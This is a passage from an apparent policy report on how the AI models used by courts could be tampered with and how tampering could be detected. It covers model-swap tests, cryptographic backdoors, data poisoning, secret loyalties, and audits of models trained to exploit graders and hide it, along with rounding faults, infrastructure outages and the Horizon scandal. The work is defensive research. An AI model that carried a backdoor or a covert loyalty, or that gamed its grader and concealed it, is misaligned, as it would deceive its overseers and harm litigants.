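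The researchers tried 16 combinations of substitute model and type of request, with the substitute writing a tenth of the replies. With 200 requests, which cost less than 16 US cents, the test detected the substitution at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 combinations. It wrongly flagged each of 26 honest services at most 6.9 per cent of the time. In one combination, it never detected the substitution, even with 400 requests. The substitute in that case was the previous release of the same model, running on its developer's own platform with default settings, which is close to a supplier quietly restoring an old version. The test also requires a copy of the genuine weights, so a court could not use it on closed models such as those behind Learned Hand.

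These tests all assume that the substitute model answers a random share of requests, so they would miss a rule that sends it only one landlord's cases. Cai and colleagues describe a similar trick, in which a supplier recognises likely test questions and sends only those to the genuine model. They conclude that no software method available to customers reliably exposes a determined supplier, and put more hope in hardware that can prove which model ran.

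### Watching a service for changes

A court may not need to identify the model if it can tell whether the model has changed since the court tested it. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a very cheap way to check. A language model gives every possible next fragment of text a probability, and some services disclose the highest few. The researchers sent the single letter "x" to each service every hour and recorded the probabilities for the first fragment of the reply. These vary slightly even when the model is unchanged, partly because of numerical differences between machines, so the researchers compared the average of 24 readings with the average of the previous 24. In laboratory trials the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning, though it was much less sensitive to LoRA. Checking one service every hour for a year would cost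 about 14 cents at GPT-4.1 prices.

Researchers watched 189 services from ten providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or a little under one per service per year. Of these, 34 affected models whose weights anyone can download, where users might expect the provider to keep running the published file. None affected OpenAI's 19 services. The researchers asked some providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. The method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware. It also needs probabilities that only 23 per cent of the services on one large marketplace disclosed.

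In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) showed how to detect changes to a model without using probabilities. At the lowest temperature, a model normally begins its reply to a given input with the same fragment every time. For some inputs, two fragments are almost equally likely to come first, and the reply varies. A tiny change to the weights breaks the tie, so the variation stops. They proved that as the temperature approaches zero, ordinary inputs become useless for detecting small changes, while the sensitivity of tied inputs grows without limit. On most of the services they tried, they found tied inputs with fewer than 1,500 requests, and monitoring then cost about a thirtieth as much as with earlier text-only methods.

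They also cite faults in Anthropic's infrastructure in 2025 that affected 16 per cent of requests to one Claude model at their peak and went undetected for weeks. A court that ran a check like theirs would have a better chance of noticing such a fault, and would know when to repeat its own tests on old cases. At about one alarm a year per model, this work would be manageable. But like the substitution tests, the check would miss a model that changes only for certain parties, because the model would still answer "x" as before.

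### Backdoors that no test can find

A hash check on a court's own copy of the weights cannot reveal what the supplier put into them before delivery. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a supplier can plant a backdoor that no practical test will reveal. In the paper's example, a bank hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it alter any application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, so that the model approves it, and it could sell this service to applicants. The supplier of a court's model could similarly sell litigants small changes to the sum claimed that would make the model decide in their favour.

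Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor undetectable if no auditor with a realistic amount of computing time can do noticeably better than guessing whether a model was honestly trained or has the backdoor. They prove undetectability against two kinds of auditor. A black-box auditor can only give the model inputs and look at the outputs, while a white-box auditor can also read every weight.

The black-box theorem covers every classifier, meaning a model that sorts inputs into categories such as "approve" and "refuse", however the supplier trained it. It assumes only that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse), as does most of modern cryptography. The supplier adds a part to the model that treats some of each input as a message and the rest as a digital signature on it. Ordinary inputs do not contain a valid signature, so the added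 part does nothing. When the holder of the key inserts a valid signature, the added part sets the answer. An auditor without the key would have to forge a signature to find such an input, so testing more sample cases does not help. An auditor who read the weights might well spot the added part, because this design does not hide it, but still could not find an input that activates it.

The white-box theorem is much stronger but covers only small, simple networks. These give their answer according to the sign of

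Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

where x is the input and the supplier trains only the weights wᵢ. The numbers gᵢ and bᵢ are normally random. A dishonest supplier instead draws them in a way that conceals a secret pattern and then trains the model exactly as an honest supplier would. Adding the secret to an input reverses the sign of every cosine, and so reverses the answer. Distinguishing these numbers from truly random ones is as hard as certain problems about grids of points in many dimensions, which cryptographers also use for encryption meant to resist quantum computers. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for another simple kind of network under a different assumption. Even a court that chose the data and verified each step of training would be deceived unless it also controlled the random numbers.

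The white-box theorem does not cover the large language models in judicial AI, because they have many layers and their suppliers train all the weights after the random start. Goldwasser and colleagues call the theorem a proof of concept. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the guarantee to language models and to any training method, provided the supplier obfuscates the finished model, which means rewriting it so that it computes the same results without revealing how. A supplier might say that it did this to protect trade secrets. A court could refuse to accept an obfuscated model, which would rule out the backdoors that the 2024 paper proves undetectable, though other backdoors might remain.

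A leaked email or an employee who discloses it could still expose an undetectable backdoor, because the theorems concern only what an auditor can learn from the model. In the white-box version, anyone who obtains one ordinary input and its altered counterpart can also recover the secret by subtracting one from the other.

A court cannot rely on further training to remove a backdoor it has not found. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a supplier can rebuild any network, with one extra layer, so that it behaves identically but ordinary training no longer changes it. A court that tried to fine-tune such a model would see no change, which ought to make it suspicious. A careful supplier would want a backdoor that survives while the rest of the model keeps learning, which this theorem does not provide.

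Users can sometimes remove a backdoor's effects without detecting it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see. Suppose a program adds numbers correctly except for some secret pairs. Instead of asking for x + y, the user can pick a random number u, ask for x + u and y − u, and then ask for the sum of the two results. Each question now contains random numbers, so it will rarely match a secret pair. Repeating the process and taking the majority answer makes an error very unlikely. The researchers prove similar results for models whose correct answers closely follow certain mathematical forms, such as linear functions and polynomials. These results don't cover a model that decides tenancy disputes, because nobody has such a formula for who should win.

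The same paper describes a cruder backdoor, in which a tax office's supplier trains a model to approve the returns of people on a secret list. Nobody on the list has to alter anything or even know about it. A court could block the simplest version by replacing the parties' names with neutral labels before the model reads the file, although in a small town the facts may identify them anyway.

### Poisoned training data

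Someone who never touches the model can also plant a backdoor by contributing to its training data. Suppliers collect much of this data from the public web, where almost anyone can publish. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how many harmful documents this would take. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights each. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into the training data, each containing some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. They wanted the model to write normally until it met the trigger and then produce nonsense.

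The attack failed with 100 documents and worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-weight model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text. Researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would be impractical for a large model. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they used fine-tuning to teach a Llama model a more serious behaviour, complying with harmful requests only when the trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether this worked, even when the number of honest examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

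This matters to a court that fine-tunes a model on its own documents. In the database that Brazil's STJ plans, 250 items would be fewer than one in every 100,000. A database administrator could add that many without affecting any statistic that people watch.

The main experiment by Souly and colleagues tested a harmless behaviour that is easy to learn and notice. Favouring one side while writing sensible legal prose is much subtler, and they leave open whether teaching it would take more documents. Their largest model was also small compared with the leading commercial ones. They did not test whether a backdoor planted during the initial training survives the later training that turns a raw model into a safe assistant, and they call earlier findings on this inconclusive. In one of their experiments, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

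### Secret loyalties

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe secret loyalties, a more flexible danger than backdoors, which depend on a trigger. An AI system has a secret loyalty if it covertly serves one person or small group while appearing to serve the institution that uses it. They are mainly concerned that someone could use such systems to seize power. For example, the head of an AI company might train the loyalty into a model, which might pass it on if it later helped to build its successors.

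A court model loyal to a minister would not need a code word to trigger its bias. It could work out from the facts that a dispute over a building permit mattered to the minister, and write slightly stronger reasons for the ministry's side. Its drafts in thousands of other cases would be fair, so an audit of average results would not detect the bias.

Training a loyalty into the model would probably not be easy. The model would have to learn whose interests count, when to act on them and when to hold back. Fine-tuning in one area also tends to affect replies in others, as Chauvin and colleagues note, so the loyalty might show up where users would see it. Many people work on a large model, and any of them might notice strange training data and tell others. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar would answer that AI is taking over their work, so a plot would need fewer accomplices.

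A government that commissions its own model for its courts could have a hidden loyalty trained into the weights, starting with something as crude as a list of favoured names. A minister could get the same result more simply through the system prompt or the assignment of judges. But the government would have a reason to prefer the hidden method, because an investigator may find and read an altered prompt but could not read a loyalty in the weights the same way.

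### Searching a model for hidden behaviour

Researchers test how well auditors can detect hidden behaviour by planting some in a model and asking others to look for it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes one such test. The researchers trained a model to exploit known flaws in the program that graded its answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then had three days to work out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could study the weights and the training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only question the model, failed. A court that rents a model over the internet is in the same position as the fourth team.

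Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, gave the same puzzle to an AI agent. It found the answer in 13 per cent of its attempts, or 42 per cent when another agent combined the findings of many attempts. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a larger test, *AuditBench*, with 56 models. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty, and does not admit to it when asked. Their AI auditor did best with tools that put many varied questions to the model, while tools for looking inside it helped only sometimes. The results also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Models that had learned it from example conversations were harder to audit than those that had learned it from documents, and models trained more strongly against confessing were harder still.

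In these exercises there is always something to find, but a court's auditor would not know whether there was and would have to interpret a search that found nothing. Suppose the court thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its model has a planted behaviour, and the audit catches 42 per cent of such behaviours and never raises a false alarm. A clean result would reduce the chance only to about 6 per cent. The true figure could be higher, because someone tampering with a court's model will probably try harder to hide it than researchers building a test.

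A court whose audit found a weakness in its model might be unable to repair it completely. Musser and colleagues expect organisations to keep running some AI systems with known weaknesses for this reason. A court that relied on one model for 200,000 drafts a year would be under strong pressure to do the same.

Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model as it produces an answer, may eventually give auditors better tools. In "Interpretability team priorities update" (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic writes that a complete account of how a model works has proved difficult, so the team is turning to safety work that can produce results within 18 months. It is making progress with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on them, but the team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough as a primary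 defence. They also need access to the model's internal activity, which suppliers of closed models normally don't share. A court would therefore have to ask the supplier to run the tools and rely on the supplier's word about its own model.

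## Updates to operating systems, drivers and chips

A court that trusts its supplier and checks the hash of its model every morning can still get different drafts after a routine update to the software the model runs on. The model and the program that checks it both run on an operating system. The core of that system, the kernel, controls the machine from startup to shutdown. Other programs reach the disk, memory and network through the kernel.

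### What the operating system controls

When an administrator starts the small-claims system, the kernel loads the system's code and model weights from the disk. An altered kernel could load different code or weights. It could also supply the original weights to the hashing program and different ones to the drafting program, so the morning check would still succeed.

The kernel also controls which program may use which part of the memory, and it can read and change all of it. An altered kernel could change the model's text before it reached the judge's screen. Programs also get the time from the kernel, so an altered one could run the clock two minutes fast around midnight and make a punctual filing look late. Log entries pass through the kernel on their way to the disk, and an altered kernel could drop the entry that recorded an unusual login. Sending copies of the logs to a second machine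 helps only if the first machine sends accurate ones.

Many drivers run inside the kernel and share its powers. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the security firm uses a kernel driver because it loads early in start-up, observes programs starting and files changing, and can block either. A supplier with a driver like this has great power over a court's machines, even if its product has nothing to do with law. Firmware runs below the kernel and can interfere with it. In a rented cloud, the hypervisor, the host's program that divides one machine among several customers, can also interfere with the kernel.

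An update at any of these levels can stop the system, change its output by accident, or change its output on purpose. Stoppages are the easiest to notice.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty file that crashed Windows computers around the world. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines were affected, according to *CrowdStrike Outage*, a summary by CHDS, a US centre for homeland security studies.

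The file contained patterns for detecting attacks. Since February, one part of CrowdStrike's software had been written to expect 21 pieces of information about certain events, while another part supplied only 20. The mismatch did no harm for five months because every earlier file, and every test, accepted any value in the 21st place. The July file was the first to require a particular value there. The driver tried to read past the end of the list and, because it was running in the kernel, crashed the whole machine. CrowdStrike had checked the file with a program that was also written for 21 pieces, and had not released the file in stages. It now releases such files in stages and lets customers choose when to receive them.

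CrowdStrike puts each new version of its software through Microsoft's certification tests, but it classes files like the July one as configuration data, not new versions. It can send these files out at any time to change what the certified driver looks for. A court that had hashed the driver the morning the July file went out would have found it unchanged.

Maryland closed all its courts to the public that day except for emergencies. The Maryland Judiciary's *Maryland courts closing to public due to worldwide Microsoft outage* (2024) did not mention CrowdStrike, but CBS News' *Maryland hospitals take preventative measures, courts close over Microsoft outage* traced the problem to the company. In Massachusetts, about half of the judiciary's workstations were down and recording systems failed in some courthouses, according to ABC News' *Internet outage latest*. A hearing in Harvey Weinstein's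 criminal case in New York started 90 minutes late. CrowdStrike corrected the file within an hour and a half, but staff had to repair many of the crashed machines by hand, and getting about 99 per cent of them back online took ten days.

A crash could let an insider influence which judge hears a case, even though it does not falsify a ruling. If the software that assigns judges is down, someone has to assign urgent cases by hand. The North Macedonian court president sent cases to particular judges by assigning them by hand.

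### Rounding and the order of a sum

Accidental changes to a model's output often begin with rounding. In standard double precision, a computer keeps about 16 significant digits of each number. The sum of 10^16 and 1 has 17 digits, so the computer rounds it back to 10^16 and loses the 1. The result of a longer calculation then depends on its order:

(10^16 + 1) − 10^16 = 0

(10^16 − 10^16) + 1 = 1

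Language models usually work with 16-bit numbers, which are much less precise. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in BF16, a common 16-bit format. Adding 0.0016 to 0.0027 and then adding 1 gives about 1.008, but adding 0.0016 to 1 and then adding 0.0027 gives exactly 1.

A model adds up long lists of such numbers for every fragment of text it writes. A graphics processor splits each sum among many small units, and its software picks the fastest split for the current workload. Suppliers process many users' requests together in a batch, so the rounding depends on how busy the server is. Willison (2025) quotes researchers at the company Thinking Machines who consider this the main reason hosted models give different answers to the same question. In the small-claims system, the wording of a tenant's draft could depend on how many other cases the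 server was handling at the time.

These differences are tiny, but they matter when two fragments are almost equally likely. In one run that Yuan and colleagues recorded, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent. In another run on the same question, "have" was at 46.65 per cent and "know" at 46.64 per cent. The model always took the more likely word, so the answers diverged at that point.

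Once two versions of an answer differ, they rarely converge again, because a model chooses each fragment of text based on all the earlier ones. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) put 350 requests to a small Llama model, first one at a time and then under load. The two versions of an answer typically matched for hundreds of fragments, but diverged almost immediately after the first difference.

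A model's answers can also depend on the hardware. Yuan and colleagues tried 12 set-ups that varied the type and number of graphics processors and the batch size, all at temperature zero. In the 16-bit format BF16, one model with seven billion weights gave diverging answers to more than 90 per cent of the problems in a mathematics test. With 32-bit numbers the figure was 2.2 per cent. On a harder test of only 30 questions, the model's BF16 score had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the set-ups, or fewer than three answers. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that new drivers and software libraries can change the low-level arithmetic too. A driver update that closes a security hole may therefore change a court's drafts even though nobody has touched the model.

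Different wording often leads to the same result, but not always in hard cases. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) asked three leading models of the time who should win each of 500 US federal appeals in which one judge had dissented. They put each question to each model 20 times at temperature zero. Claude 3.5 changed sides at least once on 10.6 per cent of the questions, GPT-4o on 43 per cent and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4 per cent. A legal expert who read pairs of contradictory answers found no unsound analysis, only differences in how the answers weighed the arguments. Rounding is a plausible cause, but outsiders cannot confirm it because the companies do not disclose how they run the models. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found lower flip rates, 2.8 and 7.9 per cent at temperature zero, in two models grading other models' work.

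Each year, about 3,000 of the small-claims system's disputes between companies and customers are nearly balanced. If its model were as unstable on these as Claude 3.5 was on the appeals, around 320 of them could go either way for no legal reason. This would be unfair to the parties, and it would also help anyone who tampered with the system to hide it. If a losing party reran the case and got the opposite result, that wouldn't prove tampering, because a system that nobody has tampered with sometimes does the same.

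### Three faults at Anthropic

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, describes faults that made its Claude models' answers worse for several weeks. The company blames infrastructure alone and says it never lowers quality to cope with demand.

On 5 August a routing error began sending some requests for the Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer texts. The error affected about 0.8 per cent of the model's requests until 29 August, when a routine change to the way Anthropic spread work among its servers made it much more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16 per cent of requests. Some users were affected more than others, because once a user's request had gone to the wrong server, later ones were likely to go there too. About 30 per cent of the people using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one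 message sent to the wrong server.

On 25 August, a wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips caused some models to occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. At about the same time, engineers rewrote the code that picks the next fragment of text. They removed an old workaround because they thought they had fixed the underlying problem, but it had been hiding a fault in the compiler for those chips. With the workaround gone, the program sometimes discarded the most likely fragment. This happened only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and turning on debugging tools could change the program's behaviour.

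Users started to complain in early August, but Anthropic didn't start investigating until near the end of the month. It deployed the first fix for the routing error on 4 September, 30 days after the error began, and rolled back the other changes between 2 and 12 September. Its tests had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy controls also limited which conversations its engineers could read. A supplier to courts would probably face tighter limits, since many case files are confidential.

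If the small-claims system had used Sonnet 4 that August, then at first about six of its 800 drafts a day would have gone to the wrong servers. A judge who received a poor draft would have had no reason to connect it with the other five. A hidden rule designed to misroute one landlord's cases could produce the same symptoms.

### The price of repeatable output

Suppliers can make a model's output repeatable by forcing the processor to add numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch, but this is slow. Gond and colleagues measured a server that produced 931 fragments of text a second while handling 11 ordinary requests. When one of the 11 needed repeatable output, the whole batch slowed to about 415 a second. They propose letting the model write at full speed, then rechecking each stretch of text under fixed conditions and going back to the last matching fragment whenever the two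 versions differ. Most of the slowdown then falls on the requests that need repeatable output.

*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that the fixed order reduced a server's output by as much as 74 per cent. Its alternative method reads each prompt separately, then keeps the batch at a constant size while the model writes, filling empty places with dummy text. This produced 15 to 324 per cent more output than the fixed-order method. The dummy text wastes computation when few requests are running, so the method would best suit a court that collected the day's cases and drafted them all overnight.

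Using 32-bit numbers is simpler, but Yuan and colleagues report that it doubles the memory and time a model needs and does not remove every difference. They propose storing the weights in 16 bits and calculating in 32, which uses 34 per cent less memory than full 32-bit operation. With this method, fewer than 3.4 per cent of answers diverged.

For the small-claims system, even a fourfold increase in computation might be acceptable, since 800 drafts a day is a small load for a modern server. Updates are a harder problem, because Zhao and colleagues guarantee identical output only on the same hardware, with the same low-level software and number format. After a driver update, the court could no longer count on reproducing last month's drafts exactly unless it had kept a machine in its old state.

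### Deliberate changes

A person who can install an altered kernel or driver has little need for sophisticated attacks on the model. Modern operating systems normally refuse drivers without an approved digital signature, so an outsider would have to steal a signing key or find a flaw in the check. The makers of Stuxnet, a program discovered in 2010 that sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, signed its drivers with keys stolen from two Taiwanese companies. The program altered the centrifuges' control code, hid the change from engineers who inspected the code, and showed operators recordings of normal readings. No comparable attack on a court is publicly known, but the same methods would work just as well for hiding an altered filter on precedents.

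A model's supplier can also plant a backdoor that an unaltered compiler switches on. Compilers for AI models translate a model into a form that runs quickly on a particular chip, and they reorder its arithmetic, which changes how some results are rounded. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes models trained so that these rounding differences activate a backdoor. The trigger had no effect before compilation, when four detection tools found nothing wrong, but it worked every time afterwards. The models' answers to ordinary inputs stayed the same. The attacker has to train the model, run it through a copy of the victim's compiler or a similar one, and persuade someone to use the model. Many such compilers are public. The main experiments used six fairly small models that sort inputs into categories, so they don't show that the method could steer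 a long legal draft.

Chen and colleagues also examined 100 of the most downloaded public models, none of which showed signs of tampering. In 31 of them, they found inputs for which compilation alone changed the model's answer. A court that tests a downloaded model and then compiles it for its own chips has therefore tested something slightly different from what it runs. It should test the compiled version, although this would not reveal a trigger that the testers did not know about.

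An attacker can also exploit faults in memory chips. If a program reads the same rows of a chip very rapidly, electrical charge can leak from neighbouring rows and change the bits stored there. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) were the first to do this on a separate graphics card, an Nvidia A6000. They changed one bit of one weight in each of five image-recognition models, and accuracy fell by 56 to 80 per cent. The file on the disk did not change, so its hash would still have been correct.

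The attacker in this experiment had to be able to run programs on the same graphics card as the victim, which can happen when a cloud company shares one card among customers. The experiment also assumed that the card's error correction was off, which some cloud customers choose for more speed and memory. A court can largely avoid the attack by using its own cards and leaving error correction on. The attack also made the model suddenly get most answers wrong, which would alarm judges, while a corrupt insider would want a model that was wrong only in chosen cases. Lin and colleagues cite earlier research that used changed bits to plant backdoors. A backdoor would suit the insider better, but planting one requires control over which bits change.

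### Patching a tested system

A court that tests its system once and then refuses every update to avoid these risks leaves known flaws unfixed. A published patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. In May 2017 WannaCry, a ransomware attack that locked victims' files and demanded payment, disrupted about a third of the National Health Service trusts in England through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier. Fortune's *36 courthouses of the largest trial court in the U.S. closed* (2024) reported that another ransomware attack closed Los Angeles County Superior Court in July 2024. The court is now testing Learned Hand's AI clerk.

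But a court that installs the patch is no longer running the system it tested. Makers of voting machines and medical devices have faced this dilemma for years, and the two industries have settled it differently.

In the United States, federal certification of a voting machine covers an exact version of its software, and an accredited laboratory has to review even minor changes. This makes it harder to slip in an unauthorised change, but it also delays repairs. In June 2022 the federal cybersecurity agency disclosed flaws in touchscreen machines that Georgia used statewide, though it had no evidence that anyone had exploited them in an election. A corrected version received federal certification in March 2023. Georgia decided to wait until after the November 2024 presidential election to install it, because the state would have had to update tens of thousands of machines.

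Regulators of medical devices give more weight to speed. The US Food and Drug Administration generally does not review routine security patches before a manufacturer issues them, but the manufacturer must check that the device still works safely. Since 2023, federal law has required makers of new internet-capable devices to plan for regular security updates and for urgent ones in between. For devices that use AI, the agency can also approve planned changes in advance, and the tests that each must pass.

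A judicial AI is in daily use and takes in documents from outside, so it is more like hospital equipment than a voting machine that sits in a warehouse most of the year. Georgia could also fall back on paper ballots, which officials can recount without the machines. But the medical approach relies on the manufacturer to test its own patch, and a court has to consider that the manufacturer, or someone who gives it orders, may be the one tampering.

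The court could immediately patch the computers that receive filings and keep the drafting model on a separate machine with no internet connection, where fewer flaws are urgent. That machine would still need occasional updates. The court could test each one on a copy of the machine first, except perhaps for urgent patches, which need their own approval procedure.

Suppose the court reruns 1,000 old small-claims cases on the patched copy. If one in twenty is nearly balanced, and the model is as unstable on those as Claude 3.5 was on the appeals, rounding would change the winner in about five cases at most. An update that also favoured one side enough to change the winner in one case in a hundred would add about ten more changes, all in that side's favour. A handful of changes in both directions would be normal, but the court would have good reason to hold back an update that added ten in one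 direction.

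## What administrators and suppliers with full access can do

Testing an update on old cases helps only if the administrator then installs the version that passed. Somebody has to be able to change the system, because disks fail, staff forget passwords and suppliers stop supporting old programs. Routine maintenance requires at least seven powers, and the small-claims system's administrators could misuse each of them.

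| Power | Why maintenance needs it | Possible misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Reading files and drafts | Finding out why a draft failed to save | Telling a party the result before the judge signs |
| Editing records | Correcting a wrong date or a misfiled document | Removing a document, or making a late filing look punctual |
| Changing settings | Adjusting the prompt or the search after a fault | Tilting rulings towards one kind of party |
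| Using another person's account | Reproducing a problem that only one judge sees | Approving a draft in the judge's name |
| Holding signing keys | Releasing an urgent repair | Signing an altered program as genuine |
| Restoring backups | Recovering from a crash or ransomware | Bringing back a record from before an unwelcome correction |
| Deleting logs | Freeing disk space | Destroying the evidence of any other misuse |

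Even reading draft rulings, which looks like the most harmless use of full access, can hurt litigants. Suppose an administrator tells a landlord with forty pending cases which drafts go against it. The landlord can offer those tenants a small settlement before the judge signs, and fight the other cases. Nobody has altered a ruling, and the tenants who settle never learn that they were about to win.

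Editing records takes little technical skill. In 2017 a US federal judge sentenced a former clerk of Orange County Superior Court in California to more than 11 years in prison for taking bribes to fix over 1,000 cases, most of them traffic offences. The clerk had entered false results in the court's database. An administrator who can log in as any user could do the same, and the log would show someone else's name.

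Administrators who control a court's backups have the most power over its records when the court urgently needs those backups. In autumn 2019 malware crippled the Kammergericht, Berlin's highest regular court. Hessel and Rebmann, in *IT-Sicherheit in der Justiz*, a German paper on IT security in the courts, report that normal operation was not expected before 2020 and that judges could reach their data only through emergency computers. A court in that position will accept whatever backup its administrators produce, and few judges could say whether a document was missing from it. Central storage also makes it easy for administrators to copy files, because they already have the access an intruder would need. Hessel and Rebmann point out that such storage lets an intruder copy in minutes what a burglar would have to carry out in stacks.

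### Why encryption and access rules do not stop an administrator

Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the key can read it. This protects a court if a thief steals a disk, but the small-claims system has to decrypt each case file before the model can read it. During this, the key and the text are both in the server's memory, which an administrator with control of the operating system can read. The administrator may not need to read the memory at all, because the application decrypts files for every authorised user and the administrator decides who is authorised.

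Some organisations keep their keys in a hardware security module, a sealed device that uses a key without ever releasing it. An administrator can't copy a signing key out of the device. But the device will sign whatever an authorised program sends it, so someone who controls that program can have an altered file signed while they have access to the system.

End-to-end encryption, in which only the sender and the recipient hold keys, would keep administrators from reading judges' private messages. It can't keep them from reading drafts in a tool hosted on an ordinary server, because the tool itself has to read the text. If a court gave each judge a smart card for signing final rulings, an administrator without the card could not forge the signature, but would still control the computer that shows the judge what they are signing.

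A rule that bars administrators from sealed cases is stored in a file or database that an administrator maintains and could change. It can help to assign the servers, user accounts and logs to three different people, but a small court may employ only one administrator. German law also limits what administrators of judges' computers may do, as the section on legal rules describes.

When administrators must have broad access, a court can at least record what they do with it and store the record where they can't change it. The operator of the British Post Office's accounting system kept no such record for years.

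### What Fujitsu could change in the Post Office's accounts

The Post Office introduced the Horizon accounting software across its branches in 2000, and the technology company Fujitsu built and ran it. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who ran most branches, had to cover the shortfalls that Horizon showed. Its output was used as evidence in court, though judges did not use the software itself to decide cases. Horizon is still the best-documented case of courts misunderstanding what an operator with privileged access could do.

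The High Court's *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (2019) ruled on Horizon's reliability in a claim by 555 subpostmasters. Mr Justice Fraser found that Fujitsu could insert, edit or delete data in branch accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge. In the original version of Horizon, staff could insert a transaction at the branch's own counter, so that it appeared to be the subpostmaster's own. Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu engineer, testified to this. Fujitsu's witnesses had maintained that staff made such insertions on a central server, where they would carry a number that distinguished them from the subpostmaster's transactions. They later had to concede that Roll was right.

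The records of this access were poor. A Fujitsu design document from 2002 described support staff's access to all systems, including the computers on post office counters, as "unrestricted and unaudited". After an online version replaced the original in 2010, support staff held a role that let them change almost anything in the central database of branch transactions. A fault report in 2011 noted that this was more access than they needed and broke Fujitsu's security policy. Staff used the role more than 2,000 times. Until July 2015, the log recorded when privileged users logged on and off, but not what they did in between. Most of these sessions were probably ordinary repairs, but nobody could confirm that from the log.

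Less than a month before the trial, Jonathan Gribben, a solicitor acting for the Post Office, was still asking Fujitsu who had held which kind of access (Gribben, 2019, *Email Jonathan Gribben to Matthew Lenton, cc others re Remote access*). In its reply, Fujitsu assured him that duties had always been segregated, because people with access to the infrastructure "did not have the business knowledge to inject transaction data". This is a weak form of separation, because those people could have learned how or asked a colleague.

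The Post Office had earlier warnings. In 2014 the accountancy firm Deloitte told it that authorised Fujitsu staff could delete a sealed set of transactions and replace it with another, although they would have to fake the digital signatures. In January 2015 Paula Vennells, then chief executive, asked colleagues about remote access while preparing to face a parliamentary committee. "I need to say no it is not possible," she wrote, in an email that the public inquiry into Horizon later examined. That summer the Post Office told the BBC that nobody could edit the transactions branches had recorded.

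None of this proves that anyone at Fujitsu framed a subpostmaster. The false shortfalls that investigators have explained came mainly from bugs, and Fraser examined more than two dozen alleged bugs in the High Court's *Technical Appendix to Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (2019). But bugs sometimes gave Fujitsu a reason to consider changing branch accounts. In autumn 2010, Post Office and Fujitsu staff discussed a bug that had affected about 60 branches. One proposed fix was for Fujitsu to write a correcting entry into each branch's accounts. The meeting notes recorded a warning that this could lead to questions of "tampering".

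### The trials

The Post Office brought most of the prosecutions itself, so the supposed victim also investigated the crime and decided which documents the defence would see. The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides* reports that around 1,000 subpostmasters were wrongly prosecuted and convicted between 1999 and 2015. Dillon's *Government considers ending 'computer is right' rule following Horizon scandal* gives a figure of over 900. Totals vary partly because other bodies also prosecuted. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) brought about 100 cases with the Post Office's support, and Computer Weekly's *'It beggars belief' as DWP 'drags its heels' over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* reported in July 2026 that reviews of these cases were still running late.

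In 2024 Parliament quashed most of the convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland by statute, and Scotland passed its own law. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025) summarises findings on the human cost and on compensation. According to The Independent, the inquiry's chairman, Sir Wyn Williams, saw a "real possibility" that 13 people had killed themselves because of what happened to them. Williams left individual conduct for later volumes, but he had already blamed "wholly unacceptable behaviour" by people at the Post Office and Fujitsu, according to TechMarketView's *Post Office and Fujitsu knew about Horizon's "bugs, errors and defects"* (2025).

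English courts presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, as the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains. A subpostmaster could in theory rebut this presumption by pointing to a fault. But Fujitsu held the fault reports and the logs, and a defendant who did not know that a report existed could hardly ask for it by name.

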